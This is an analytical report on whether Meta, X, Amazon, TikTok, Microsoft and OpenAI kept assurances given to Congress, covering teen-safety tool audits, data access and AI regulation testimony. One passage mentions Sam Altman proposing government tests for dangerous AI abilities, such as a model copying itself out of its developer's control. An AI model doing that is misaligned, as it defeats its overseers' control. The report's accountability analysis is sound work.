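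That conclusion goes a little too far. "Heavily" has no threshold, and Mosseri told the Senate that December that Meta was spending about $5 billion a year on safety and security, with more than 40,000 people working on them. Blumenthal's account doesn't give the date of the refusal, so Zuckerberg may have turned Clegg down after Davis spoke. But a company can spend billions removing spam and hate speech while underfunding the team that works on bullying or compulsive use. Clegg's August message shows that a senior executive thought spending was inadequate in the area senators were asking about, and a listener could not have guessed that from Davis's answer.

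Blumenthal put the cost of 84 engineers at "about $50 million in a quarter when it earned $9.2 billion". It is unclear whether the $50 million covers a quarter or a year, but a year is more believable because the figure works out to nearly $600,000 an engineer. In that case, the engineers' cost for the quarter would have been about 0.14 per cent of profit, and the comparison, if anything, understated how affordable the request was.

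Zuckerberg did not dispute the emails at the hearing. When Blumenthal challenged him over his lawyers' use of a First Amendment defence for statements to Congress, Zuckerberg said he testified truthfully.

### What five chief executives offered in January 2024

That hearing, on 31 January 2024, brought the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and X before the Senate Judiciary Committee. It produced fewer checkable pledges than Mosseri's hearing had. Zuckerberg apologised to bereaved families in the room and said that Meta would continue its "industry leading efforts". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, wrote in *Written Testimony of Linda Yaccarino* (2024) that X had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Neither statement is specific enough for a researcher to check.

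Blumenthal asked all five companies whether they supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to design their products with more care for minors. Snap and X said yes, while Meta, TikTok and Discord did not commit.

Days before the hearing, X's head of business operations, Joe Benarroch, told Bloomberg that X aimed to hire 100 full-time staff by the end of 2024 for a moderation centre in Austin, Texas, according to TurnTo23. The staff would work mainly against child sexual exploitation. Fortune (2024) quotes Yaccarino telling senators that the centre would "bring more agents in-house to accelerate our impact". That quote doesn't include the number or the deadline, so a senator who wanted to hold X to the hiring target would have had to rely on Benarroch's interview.

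A former member of X's safety staff told Fortune that X had originally planned a team of 500 moderators. Fortune also reported that X had hired about a dozen people in Austin by early February. That was 11 months before the deadline, and no published headcount appears to show whether X met it.

### Teen Accounts and the test of 47 tools

Meta's biggest child-safety launch after the hearing was Instagram Teen Accounts, introduced in September 2024, shortly before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act. Teenagers would automatically get private accounts and the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. The app would mute notifications overnight and remind them to leave after 60 minutes a day. Children under 16 would need a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

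Early outside checks were unfavourable. 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's rights charity, concluded that minors with Teen Accounts still faced inappropriate content and contact. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, ran the first round of a larger test in March 2025. He repeated the work in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The other partners were Fairplay, which published the test that September, and two groups that bereaved parents had helped to found, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS.

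The testers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test without uploading harmful material. For the other 47, they wrote scenarios and acted them out on iPhones with dummy accounts. The accounts posed as teenagers, a supervising parent, and adults or teenagers trying to reach a victim. The testers recorded their screens and checked the teenage accounts when new and again after two weeks.

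They then gave each tool a colour:

- Red meant that the tool had gone, or that someone could get round it by accident or in less than three minutes.
- Yellow meant that it worked as described but had a serious limit, such as being off by default or only reducing harm.
- Green meant that it worked, was on by default, prevented harm and benefited users in general.

Thirty tools were rated red (64 per cent), nine yellow (19 per cent) and eight green (17 per cent). The results varied a good deal by subject. The figures below for sensitive content are the total minus the other groups.

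| Kind of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Protections against sensitive content performed worst in the 2025 test. Instagram blocked searches for self-harm material if the user typed a known phrase in full, but partial or misspelled phrases brought up accounts that promoted self-harm. Some terms that Instagram blocked in English worked in Spanish. After a test account viewed such material, other parts of the app began to recommend more of it. Blumenthal's staff had reported a similar result in 2021, when they created a teenager's account and followed a few accounts that promoted eating disorders. Within an hour, Instagram was recommending only accounts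 of that kind. Mosseri had told the Senate that Instagram was building stricter recommendations for teenagers. Meta did introduce stricter settings, but they did not stop these recommendations in the 2025 test.

Mosseri told senators in 2021 that Instagram no longer let adults message under-18s who did not follow them. In March 2025, Béjar found that an adult could start a private chat by replying to a teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta had closed this route by April, but it left existing conversations in place without a warning. Mosseri's statement may have been true when he made it, since nobody knows when the gap opened. A feature that works at the time of a hearing can still fail later, so it needs to be tested again.

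Mosseri had also described technology that hid teenagers' accounts from adults who had behaved suspiciously. The testers saw no sign of it, and their adult accounts could easily find and follow teenagers. This evidence is weaker, because Instagram may never have classed those adult accounts as suspicious. But Instagram did encourage the testers' teenage accounts to follow adults they did not know.

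Some tools did work. Daily Sabah cited quiet mode, which silences notifications at night, and the requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings. The testers also praised Restrict, which lets a teenager limit a bully's access without the bully knowing.

### How far the 64 per cent can be trusted

Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent, and called it "misleading" and "speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer's *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens, Report Finds*. Parts of the report are speculative. Fairplay and its partners argued that Meta's safety launches were mostly public relations, but testing whether a tool works cannot show why a company built it. The findings about individual tools are better supported, because the testers published the scenario and result for each one.

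Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, claimed in the press release *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) that more than 80 per cent of the tools "do not work as advertised". He counted tools rated yellow as failures, but the report's scoring rules define those as working as described. Under those rules, 17 of the 47 tools, or 36 per cent, worked as described. That is still a poor result, but it is about twice the share that Golin's figure implies.

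The 47 items are also announcements rather than separate tools. Two were marked down for the same gap in messaging, several concerned the same search box, and one was the extension of Teen Accounts to the European Union, which added no feature. The percentages therefore describe how well Meta's announcements held up, which is a reasonable test of its promises but a rough measure of the app's safety.

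The testers also did not measure how often real teenagers come to harm. Mosseri had raised a similar objection in 2021, when Senator Mike Lee described what a dummy account had been shown. Mosseri replied that one or two examples did not show what happened across the platform. He was right about frequency, but a few examples are enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and companies had made several such claims.

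A second audit, in 2026, had similar results. Researchers from the same two universities tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and 51 failed, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Northeastern University reported that nine were missing and 34 were broken. That leaves eight that worked but that the researchers thought were too hard for a child to find. On Snapchat, adults could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction. Every platform failed on at least half its features, so the problem is not limited to Meta.

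Laura Edelson of Northeastern worked on both audits, so this one is not a fully independent confirmation of the first, though the New York Times reported reproducing its findings, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*. Snap, Meta and YouTube disputed the findings. Engadget corrected its article, which had implied that an Instagram feature was failing when the researchers had found that it worked as intended.

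Meta told Engadget that Teen Accounts had led teenagers to see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. If that is true, the accounts have improved outcomes despite their faults, which matters more than how many of the tools work. Outsiders could check the claim if Meta published figures from before and after the launch and explained how it collected them.

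There is even less public evidence about how many families use the tools. Cayce Savage, another former Meta employee, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the company develops safety features it knows are "largely unused". The testers also expected few parents to switch on supervision, but they did not measure this. They suggested that regulators ask Meta what share of Teen Accounts have a parent attached and how many of those parents have set a time limit. Meta could presumably answer both questions from its own records.

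### Did Meta set goals for time spent?

Tools that cut the time teenagers spend on an app can also cut its owner's revenue. Mosseri acknowledged in 2021 that Instagram makes more money, on average, when people stay longer, though he argued that users who feel bad about the time they spend on it will eventually leave. Zuckerberg testified in January 2024 that Meta's teams did not have goals for time spent.

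During a February 2026 trial in Los Angeles over harm from social media, lawyers confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails from 2014 and 2015 about increasing the time people spent on his company's services. He replied that the company had once had such goals but had since dropped them.

His reply is consistent with the testimony if he was describing Meta's practice in 2024. Emails nine or ten years old cannot show what targets the company was setting by then. If he meant that Meta never had such goals, the emails contradict him, and senators who had not seen them could easily have understood him that way. Plans and bonus criteria from the years just before the hearing would be better evidence, as would any targets for related measures, such as how often people open the app. A company can drop its targets for minutes of use and still reward staff for much the same thing.

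Plaintiffs in a separate federal case allege that Meta lied to Congress by "claiming, falsely, that it has not set out to increase the time users spend". That version of Meta's claim covers the past as well as the present, so the old emails are direct evidence against it. Both cases concern the harm that Meta's products allegedly caused, so a jury could find for or against the company without deciding whether Zuckerberg's testimony was true.

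### An advocacy group's list of contradictions

Just before Zuckerberg took the stand, The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, published *Mark Zuckerberg Lied to Congress. We Can't Trust His Testimony* (2026), a table of his statements beside internal documents. The table supports less than the title claims, because several of the statements were not testimony. One came from a Facebook post and another from remarks Mosseri made to reporters.

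Some of the group's entries do not match the originals. The group claims that Meta began making accounts private by default only in 2024, but Mosseri described that default for under-16s to the Senate in 2021, and Meta had announced it that July. The 2024 change extended it to older teenagers. The group also quotes Zuckerberg as saying "I don't think that that's my job is to make good tools". The transcription seems to run an unfinished sentence into a new one, in which he said that making good tools was his job.

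In other entries, the evidence does not contradict the statement it is paired with. Zuckerberg said that Meta does not allow sexually explicit content. The group counters with testimony from a former Instagram safety chief that accounts could collect 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Meta suspended them. If accurate, the allegation is damning about Meta's enforcement, but it does not make Zuckerberg's statement about the rule a lie.

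The group has a better case on messaging. It quotes Zuckerberg as telling the committee that adults could not message under-16s who did not follow them. Against this, it cites a 2022 internal audit that allegedly found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. These were suggestions of whom to follow, and a teenager who followed one of the adults would have allowed that adult to message them. The audit therefore shows how the rule could fail to protect teenagers even if it worked as Zuckerberg described. Béjar's discovery that an adult could start a chat through a Story contradicts Zuckerberg's statement more directly, though Béjar made the discovery more than a year after the hearing.

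The most serious entry concerns Zuckerberg's testimony that existing scientific work had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. According to the plaintiffs in the federal case, Meta designed an experiment in late 2019 in which people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. The group adds that Meta halted the study and never published the results. One short experiment would not overturn a large and disputed body of research, but if the allegation is right, Zuckerberg relied on the published evidence after his own company had withheld some of the contrary evidence.

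### Senators' unanswered letters

A written answer to the Senate has raised the same doubt. In December 2020 the Judiciary Committee asked the company whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. The company replied "No". Senators Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley cited both this answer and the experiment in a letter to Zuckerberg dated 11 March 2026 (Office of Senator Grassley, 2026).

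Meta could defend the answer as literally correct, because the experiment tested what happened when users stopped, and nothing in the senators' account suggests that it looked at teenage girls separately. But Meta had recently run the study and could have mentioned it, and a one-word reply is harder to excuse in writing than at a hearing.

The senators complained that Meta had not fully answered five letters that they or their colleagues had sent between April and September 2025. Those letters asked about advertising targeted at teenagers based on their emotional state, the safety of children in Meta's virtual-reality service, and claims that the company had misrepresented risks to young users. The senators asked whether each allegation in the court filings was accurate and gave Meta two weeks to reply. They also attached a list of internal file names supplied by whistleblowers and requested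 every record that matched, or had ever matched, a name on the list, which would include any files that had since been renamed.

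## Were assurances about data, rivals and security kept?

Outsiders could test Instagram's safety tools by opening an account, but they cannot check that way whether a company has audited an old app, kept its staff away from a rival's sales figures or stopped files from reaching colleagues in Beijing. Facebook, Amazon, TikTok and Microsoft each gave Congress assurances that are similarly hard to check between 2018 and 2024. Most of what outsiders know about how well the companies kept them comes from regulators with legal powers and from journalists who obtained internal documents.

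### Facebook's investigation of old apps

In 2007 Facebook began letting outside developers build apps that drew on its users' data. Until the company tightened its rules in 2014, an app could also collect information about a user's friends. About 300,000 people installed the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which gave its creator, Aleksandr Kogan, data on tens of millions of their friends. Many other apps had similar access.

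In his written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), Mark Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would investigate every app that had held "a large amount of information" before the 2014 change, and carry out a "full forensic audit" wherever it found suspicious activity. Facebook would also ban anyone who had misused data and "tell everyone affected". The next day he repeated most of this in his opening remarks to the House but left out the forensic audit, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's preliminary transcript, *Facebook* (2018). He set no deadline and did not define "large" or "suspicious", so Facebook could largely decide which apps the promise covered.

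Facebook did carry out the investigation, which Justice Kafker of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described in *Attorney General vs. Facebook, Inc* (2021). Facebook's own lawyers and an outside law firm, Gibson Dunn, ran it with forensic consultants, and at times as many as 300 people took part. They first sorted through millions of apps, giving priority to those that had many users, were of a type that had caused trouble before or had been reported. They gave lower priority to apps that seemed to pose less legal risk. The team then checked the backgrounds of selected developers or analysed how their apps had collected data. Finally, Facebook questioned developers and acted against those that had broken its rules.

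Sorting by risk is a sensible way to search millions of apps, but it meant many got only a brief look. The plan also seems to have changed early on. A letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) cites an internal Facebook document with "Re-Scoped Approach" in its title, from September 2018, five months after the testimony.

In September 2019, Facebook reported in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019) that it had suspended tens of thousands of apps associated with about 400 developers. Court papers unsealed in Massachusetts the same day put the number at 69,000, according to Global News' *Facebook suspends ‘tens of thousands’ of apps after Cambridge Analytica investigation*. Facebook had suspended the vast majority of the apps because their developers had not answered its emails. Archibong was fairly open about this, and added that many of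 the apps were tests that had never gone live. That is plausible, since 69,000 apps from about 400 developers is roughly 170 each.

The number of suspensions is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly Facebook looked. Facebook estimated that its ordinary enforcement staff had acted against about 370,000 apps in 2017, more than five times the number it later suspended, before Zuckerberg had promised Congress anything. The number of apps caught misusing data would be a better measure, but the available figures differ widely. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported that, according to the Massachusetts court papers, Facebook had identified about 10,000 apps that "may" have misused personal data. Kafker noted that Facebook had suspended only one app, Kogan's, for actual misuse.

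A forensic audit could establish whether suspicions about an app were justified, but Facebook has not said publicly how many it carried out. In February 2023 the Intelligence Committee's leaders, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, were still asking how many apps had triggered one. They had just learned from unsealed documents that nearly 90,000 developers in China and more than 42,000 in Russia had been able to access user data. Their staff had held numerous meetings with Facebook after 2018 about who had such access. *Senators press Zuckerberg over risk from Facebook developers in China, Russia* (The Hill, 2023) reports Meta's response that the documents concerned "a different product at a different time" and that it had shut off access to key data many years earlier. This response reasonably addresses current access but not the number of audits.

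Facebook resisted giving outsiders the details. It did not publicly name the suspended apps and tried to seal Massachusetts's court petition, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). It gave the state's attorney general the name of every suspended app, but often explained the suspensions only by group. It refused to hand over its lists of the apps it had reviewed at each stage, arguing that its lawyers had run the investigation to give legal advice. A lower court rejected most of that argument in January 2020, partly because Facebook had publicly "touted" the investigation.

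In March 2021 Kafker's court agreed that attorney-client privilege did not cover the underlying facts about the apps. It gave more protection to documents that the team had prepared with lawsuits in mind, but found that the state had a substantial need for the facts in them. Facebook was already supplying the information under a protective order during the appeal. This let a state regulator examine much of the investigation, but did not give access to the public or to Congress, which had received the promise.

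### Amazon and the sales figures of its rivals

Amazon sells its own brands on its online marketplace alongside other merchants, and it can see what those merchants sell, at what price and in what quantity. On 16 July 2019 Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, testified under oath to a House Judiciary subcommittee that "we do not use any seller data" to compete with them. When the chairman, David Cicilline, pressed him, Sutton referred instead to "individual seller data". Both statements described Amazon's practice rather than making a pledge.

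The broad version of Amazon's assurance was false by the company's own account. Ten days later, its general counsel, David Zapolsky, wrote that Amazon used aggregated sales figures to plan its own brands but prohibited using data about individual sellers. The House Judiciary Committee (2022) described this correspondence, and the press reports that contradicted Amazon, in a letter to the attorney general.

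The most damaging report appeared in the Wall Street Journal in April 2020. It described a car-trunk organiser for which one company made 99.95 per cent of the sales in its category. Amazon treated the category's figures as aggregate because someone else made the remaining 0.05 per cent, but an employee looking at the total was in effect looking at one rival's sales.

The newspaper also found that employees had broken the rule outright. It interviewed more than 20 people who had worked on Amazon's own brands, and some said that staff talked openly in meetings about using individual sellers' data. One employee had pulled a year of data on another company's seat cushion before Amazon launched its own.

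Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, was more careful than Sutton when he testified on 29 July 2020. Sutton had described what employees did, but Bezos told Representative Pramila Jayapal only that Amazon had a policy against using seller-specific data for its own brands. He added, "I can't guarantee you that that policy has never been violated". When asked, he also pledged to tell the committee the outcome of Amazon's internal investigation, including exactly when staff could use aggregate data.

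Amazon sent the outcome that October in a three-page letter. By the committee's count, only one sentence gave the relevant findings. It said that a single former employee had looked only at aggregate data on the two products the Journal had named. Amazon included no records and did not address the claim that such behaviour was common. Bezos therefore barely kept his pledge. Amazon evidently had logs of its employees' data searches, because it used them to clear that employee, so it could probably have investigated the wider claim in the same way.

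Politico later described a 2015 internal audit that warned that 4,700 employees had unauthorised access to sellers' data, and Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that Amazon had exploited such data in India. In October 2021 the House Judiciary Committee (2021) offered the company "a final opportunity" to support its testimony. Amazon blamed the reports on misunderstandings and speculation. In the committee's paraphrase, Amazon's lawyers said they had found no evidence that employees "regularly and intentionally" misused the data, which would not rule out occasional or careless misuse. The lawyers refused to provide the records behind that conclusion.

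On 9 March 2022 the committee asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon and its executives had criminally obstructed Congress. Amazon replied that "there's no factual basis for this", according to SiliconANGLE's *House panel asks DOJ to investigate whether Amazon obstructed antitrust probe* (2022). No prosecution appears to have followed. The reporting makes it hard to believe Amazon's rule was working well in 2019, but without the logs nobody can say how often employees broke it or whether Sutton knew.

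### The promise Amazon made in Europe

The European Commission opened its own investigation into the same practice in July 2019, the month Sutton testified. In November 2020 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon's reliance on merchants' private business data distorted competition, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2022). Amazon offered commitments to settle this case and a second one about how it chose which offers to feature. The Commission made the commitments legally binding in December 2022 and closed both investigations without a final ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

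Amazon promised the European Commission more than it had promised Congress. It agreed not to use non-public data from its marketplace sellers in its retail business. The commitment covers aggregate as well as individual data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. Under those terms, the car-trunk figures would be off limits whether they came from one company or several.

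The checks were different too. An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon’s EU pledges to be legally binding*. Before accepting the offer, the Commission obtained wider powers for the trustee and a complaints system open to sellers and delivery companies, according to a copy of its announcement kept by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. It also extended the commitments on Amazon's Prime programme and the display of competing offers from five years to seven, so the promise about sellers' data appears to have kept its five-year term, which would end around December 2027.

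These commitments apply only in the European Economic Area, so a merchant selling to Americans still has to rely on Amazon's internal policy. The trustee reports to the Commission, not the public, so sellers may never learn how often Amazon has had to make corrections.

### TikTok's four commitments

Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, testified on 23 March 2023, when members of Congress were already calling for a ban on the app. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, was founded in China, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. Chew (2023), in *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, made four numbered commitments, some of which were much easier to test than others.

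| Commitment | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| Keep safety, "particularly for teenagers", a top priority | No clear test, because a company can have several top priorities |
| "Firewall protected U.S. user data from unauthorized foreign access" | Inspect access logs and data flows |
| Remain a place for free expression that no government manipulates | Examine the recommendation software and the instructions given to staff |
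| Be transparent and give access to independent monitors | See whether monitors are appointed and what they can inspect |

The second commitment covered only "protected" data and ruled out only "unauthorized" access, so TikTok could still permit some transfers without breaking it.

The firewall was a programme called Project Texas. TikTok set up a US subsidiary to control Americans' data and contracted with Oracle, a US software company, to store it. The subsidiary ran the US recommendation system on Oracle's servers, while Oracle inspected the source code. Chew testified that the project had cost about $1.5 billion and that the subsidiary had nearly 1,500 employees. He said the subsidiary alone had controlled access to new protected data since January 2023, and it could grant exceptions for purposes such as legal compliance.

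Some of the design was unfinished. TikTok had only just begun deleting older US data from servers outside Oracle's control, and Chew expected to finish later that year. The strongest safeguards were proposals. A monitor and an auditor would approve the security controls, and the subsidiary would answer to a board that owed legal duties to the federal government. TikTok could not create these safeguards on its own, because the government had to approve the monitor and the board.

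In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok executives had acknowledged internally that they sometimes needed to share data with ByteDance to help train the algorithm. TikTok replied that it was carrying out its plan voluntarily and had given Oracle full access to its source code, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*.

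That April, Fortune (2024) asked TikTok about its conflicting accounts of when it had finished the work. A spokesperson replied that the secure servers had been ready since January 2023 but that TikTok was still moving US users' data into isolation, and gave no completion date. The firewall was therefore incomplete more than a year after Chew had described it to Congress, though the delay did not break a promise because he had only said what he expected.

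Justice Department lawyers made a more serious allegation in July 2024, while defending a new law against TikTok in court. According to Fortune (2024), they wrote that employees had sent sensitive information about US users through Lark, an internal messaging system, and that some of it had ended up on servers in China. They added that a search tool in Lark let staff in the US and China collect information on users' views, including on abortion and religion. These claims need some caution because the government was TikTok's opponent in the case. Chew also made his promise only in March 2023, so messages sent before then did not break it.

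### From Project Texas to a joint venture

In 2024, before it was clear whether the firewall would work, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its US business. Chew had argued against a sale in his testimony, saying that new owners "would not impose any new restrictions on data flows or access". His argument had some merit, because a change of shareholders does not by itself stop engineers in Beijing from accessing data.

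The arrangement that took effect in January 2026 has new owners but keeps much of the old design. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15 per cent of a new US joint venture. According to a company memo described by Fortune (2025), ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent and affiliates of its existing investors hold 30.1 per cent, which together make up half of the venture. US data remain in Oracle's cloud, and the venture has promised transparency reports and certification by outside firms in an announcement published by Silver Lake.

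Fortune (2026) called ownership the key difference from Project Texas. Ownership also affects how independent Oracle's checks are. In 2023 Oracle was a contractor inspecting a customer's code, which already gave it some reason to keep the customer happy, and it now owns part of the business it is supposed to keep secure.

Government lawyers seem satisfied. In July 2026 they concluded that federal employees could use TikTok again, according to Techdirt's *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts highly critical of the affair. Some members of Congress still have questions. That month Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported that the venture's security chief would appear before a House committee on 15 September. The company later pulled out of a planned appearance, and its representatives are now due at a public round table on 15 December, according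 to *The Information* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a US report. Chew had promised Congress an "open and transparent relationship", but he was speaking for a company with different owners.

### Microsoft accepts the blame

Microsoft testified after an official review had criticised its security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into its email service and compromised 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024). The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. MeriTalk reported that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the Department of Homeland Security had set up to study major attacks, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

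Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not contest any of this before the House committee on 13 June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues" in the board's report. Sixteen of the report's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and he said the company was acting on all 16 and on 18 further objectives of its own. He also promised to keep the committee "fully informed" of progress.

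Several of Smith's statements were specific enough to check. He said that Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that financial year and would add another 800 security posts in the next. He also said that it was moving the digital keys used to verify users' identities into more secure hardware, and that it had invited the federal cybersecurity agency to its headquarters for a technical briefing. His statement that Microsoft was devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security was harder to check, because he did not explain how the company had counted them.

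His most unusual assurance was that part of the pay of Microsoft's senior leaders would depend on progress towards its security plans and milestones. He did not specify how much in his written testimony, because the board of directors was due to settle the details the day before the hearing. Linking pay to security gives executives a personal reason to follow through, but the directors judge the results against plans that the company wrote itself. Microsoft later disclosed that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. The directors cut it by about half, though his total pay still rose because most of it came in shares.

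Microsoft published its first progress report on the programme in September 2024 and more in 2025. The reports made some of the work visible, but Microsoft chose what to measure and wrote up the results itself. The review board could not follow up on its recommendations for long, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

Serious failures continued in July 2025, when Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state were breaking into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft's first security update had not fully fixed the flaws. The attacks count against Smith's claim that Microsoft now put security above everything else, although one incomplete repair is weak evidence about the priorities of such a large company. They do not show that he broke his promises,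 since he had never promised an end to break-ins and had warned that security work "will never be complete".

### Which promises had an outside monitor?

Only Amazon's European promise came with an independent monitor whose role was legally binding from the start. The other promises had weaker checks or gained checks through a later dispute.

| Assurance | Outside check | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
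| Facebook's app investigation | None at first; later the Massachusetts attorney general | Names of suspended apps and, after a court fight, facts about others |
| Amazon's testimony on sellers' data | None; the House committee asked for records | A refusal, then a referral to the Justice Department |
| Amazon's commitments in Europe | An independent trustee, with a complaints system | A promise covering aggregate data; no public measure of compliance |
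| TikTok's Project Texas | Oracle, under contract; a government-approved monitor was only proposed | Inspection of source code, but no independent public account of data flows |
| Microsoft's security programme | A technical briefing offered to a federal agency | Progress reports written by Microsoft |

Legal powers made the clearest difference to what outsiders could find out. Massachusetts obtained facts about Facebook's apps that senators were still asking for in 2023. The House committee got little from Amazon by asking, and referred the matter to prosecutors. The committee was partly to blame for getting so little, because committees can subpoena documents.

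Outside pressure also changed what Amazon was willing to promise. Sutton could move from "any" data to "individual" data within a few minutes, and the members questioning him had no draft in which to compare the two versions. In Brussels, officials negotiated over a written text for months and could impose penalties if the talks failed. The stricter wording is due at least as much to that bargaining position as to the trustee, who started work only after the terms were settled.

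There is much less evidence that monitoring changed employees' behavior. Amazon may be the best company to study, because it operates under a binding rule in Europe and its own policy in the United States. A researcher with access to its search logs could compare how often staff who develop its own brands open other merchants' sales data in each market, before and after December 2022.

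## What have AI developers told legislatures, and what followed?

Amazon, TikTok and Microsoft testified mainly about their own conduct, whereas AI developers have often used hearings to recommend rules for the whole industry, which a company can later stop supporting without breaking a promise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now opposes the kind of government approval that its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to the Senate in 2023. The company has also made promises about teenagers and police referrals that are easier to test, but it made them outside hearings.

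### Altman's advice to the Senate in 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman listed three:

- A new agency would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take a licence away.
- The government would set safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.
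- Independent experts would audit models against those standards.

When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency to oversee companies like OpenAI, Altman replied, "We'd be enthusiastic about that".

Altman's support for a licensing agency was not a pledge, since OpenAI could not set one up and he did not promise to lobby for one. Independent audits are a little different because a company can commission them without waiting for Congress. In his opening statement, Altman said that OpenAI already tested "any new system" extensively before release and brought in outside experts for reviews and audits.

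Altman's testimony described OpenAI's testing practices only in general terms. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to carry out safety tests that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The same month it released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither episode contradicts the testimony, because Altman had not said how long the tests would last or that the public would see the results.

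### Was OpenAI training GPT-5?

Two months before the hearing, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He was describing the company's current practice and its plans, which it remained free to change.

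The public timeline mostly supports Altman. The six months ended in mid-November 2023, and in an interview published that week he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. In May 2024 the company said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. It released GPT-5 in August 2025.

In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had started a training run in mid-2023, partly to test a design for a model code-named Orion, which the company then expected to become GPT-5. Altman's statement could still be accurate, because testing a design is not the same as training the finished model. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5, which makes the statement even harder to fault.

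A developer chooses a model's name and can change it after training, so an assurance about "GPT-5" is little evidence of what the company is training. Senators would have learned more by asking whether OpenAI planned to train any model with more computing power than it had used for GPT-4.

### From licensing to "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. The Washington Post reported his warning that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He asked for one light-touch federal framework and said companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. He also told senators he had become more worried about regulation going too far.

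OpenAI's two main reasons for its position were thus competition with China, which makes delay harmful, and the burden of conflicting state laws. It had also cited the second reason in August 2024, when it opposed a California bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire independent auditors each year, much as Altman had recommended. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, which advised Congress rather than a state.

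But concern about conflicting state laws cannot explain why Altman turned against federal licensing, since a single federal licence would avoid the conflict. The remaining explanations are competition and speed. Both were already concerns in 2023, but Chinese developers had narrowed the gap by 2025, so a sincere change of mind is plausible.

The change may also be smaller than it appears from the two hearings. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to European officials, which Time magazine published in June 2023, that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The company was thus resisting specific rules before Altman endorsed regulation in Washington. A company can honestly support regulation in general and oppose a particular law, but lawmakers learn more from its comments on a draft than from its general support.

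By 2026 there were several such drafts. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill on developers' liability for AI catastrophes. Anthropic, a rival developer, objected that transparency laws should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The bill would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

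In June Altman visited Washington and told Congress to fund testing of AI models instead of requiring approval for them, according to *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing without approval would keep part of his 2023 proposal. Officials could still discover that a model was dangerous, but they would lack a licensing agency's power to stop its release.

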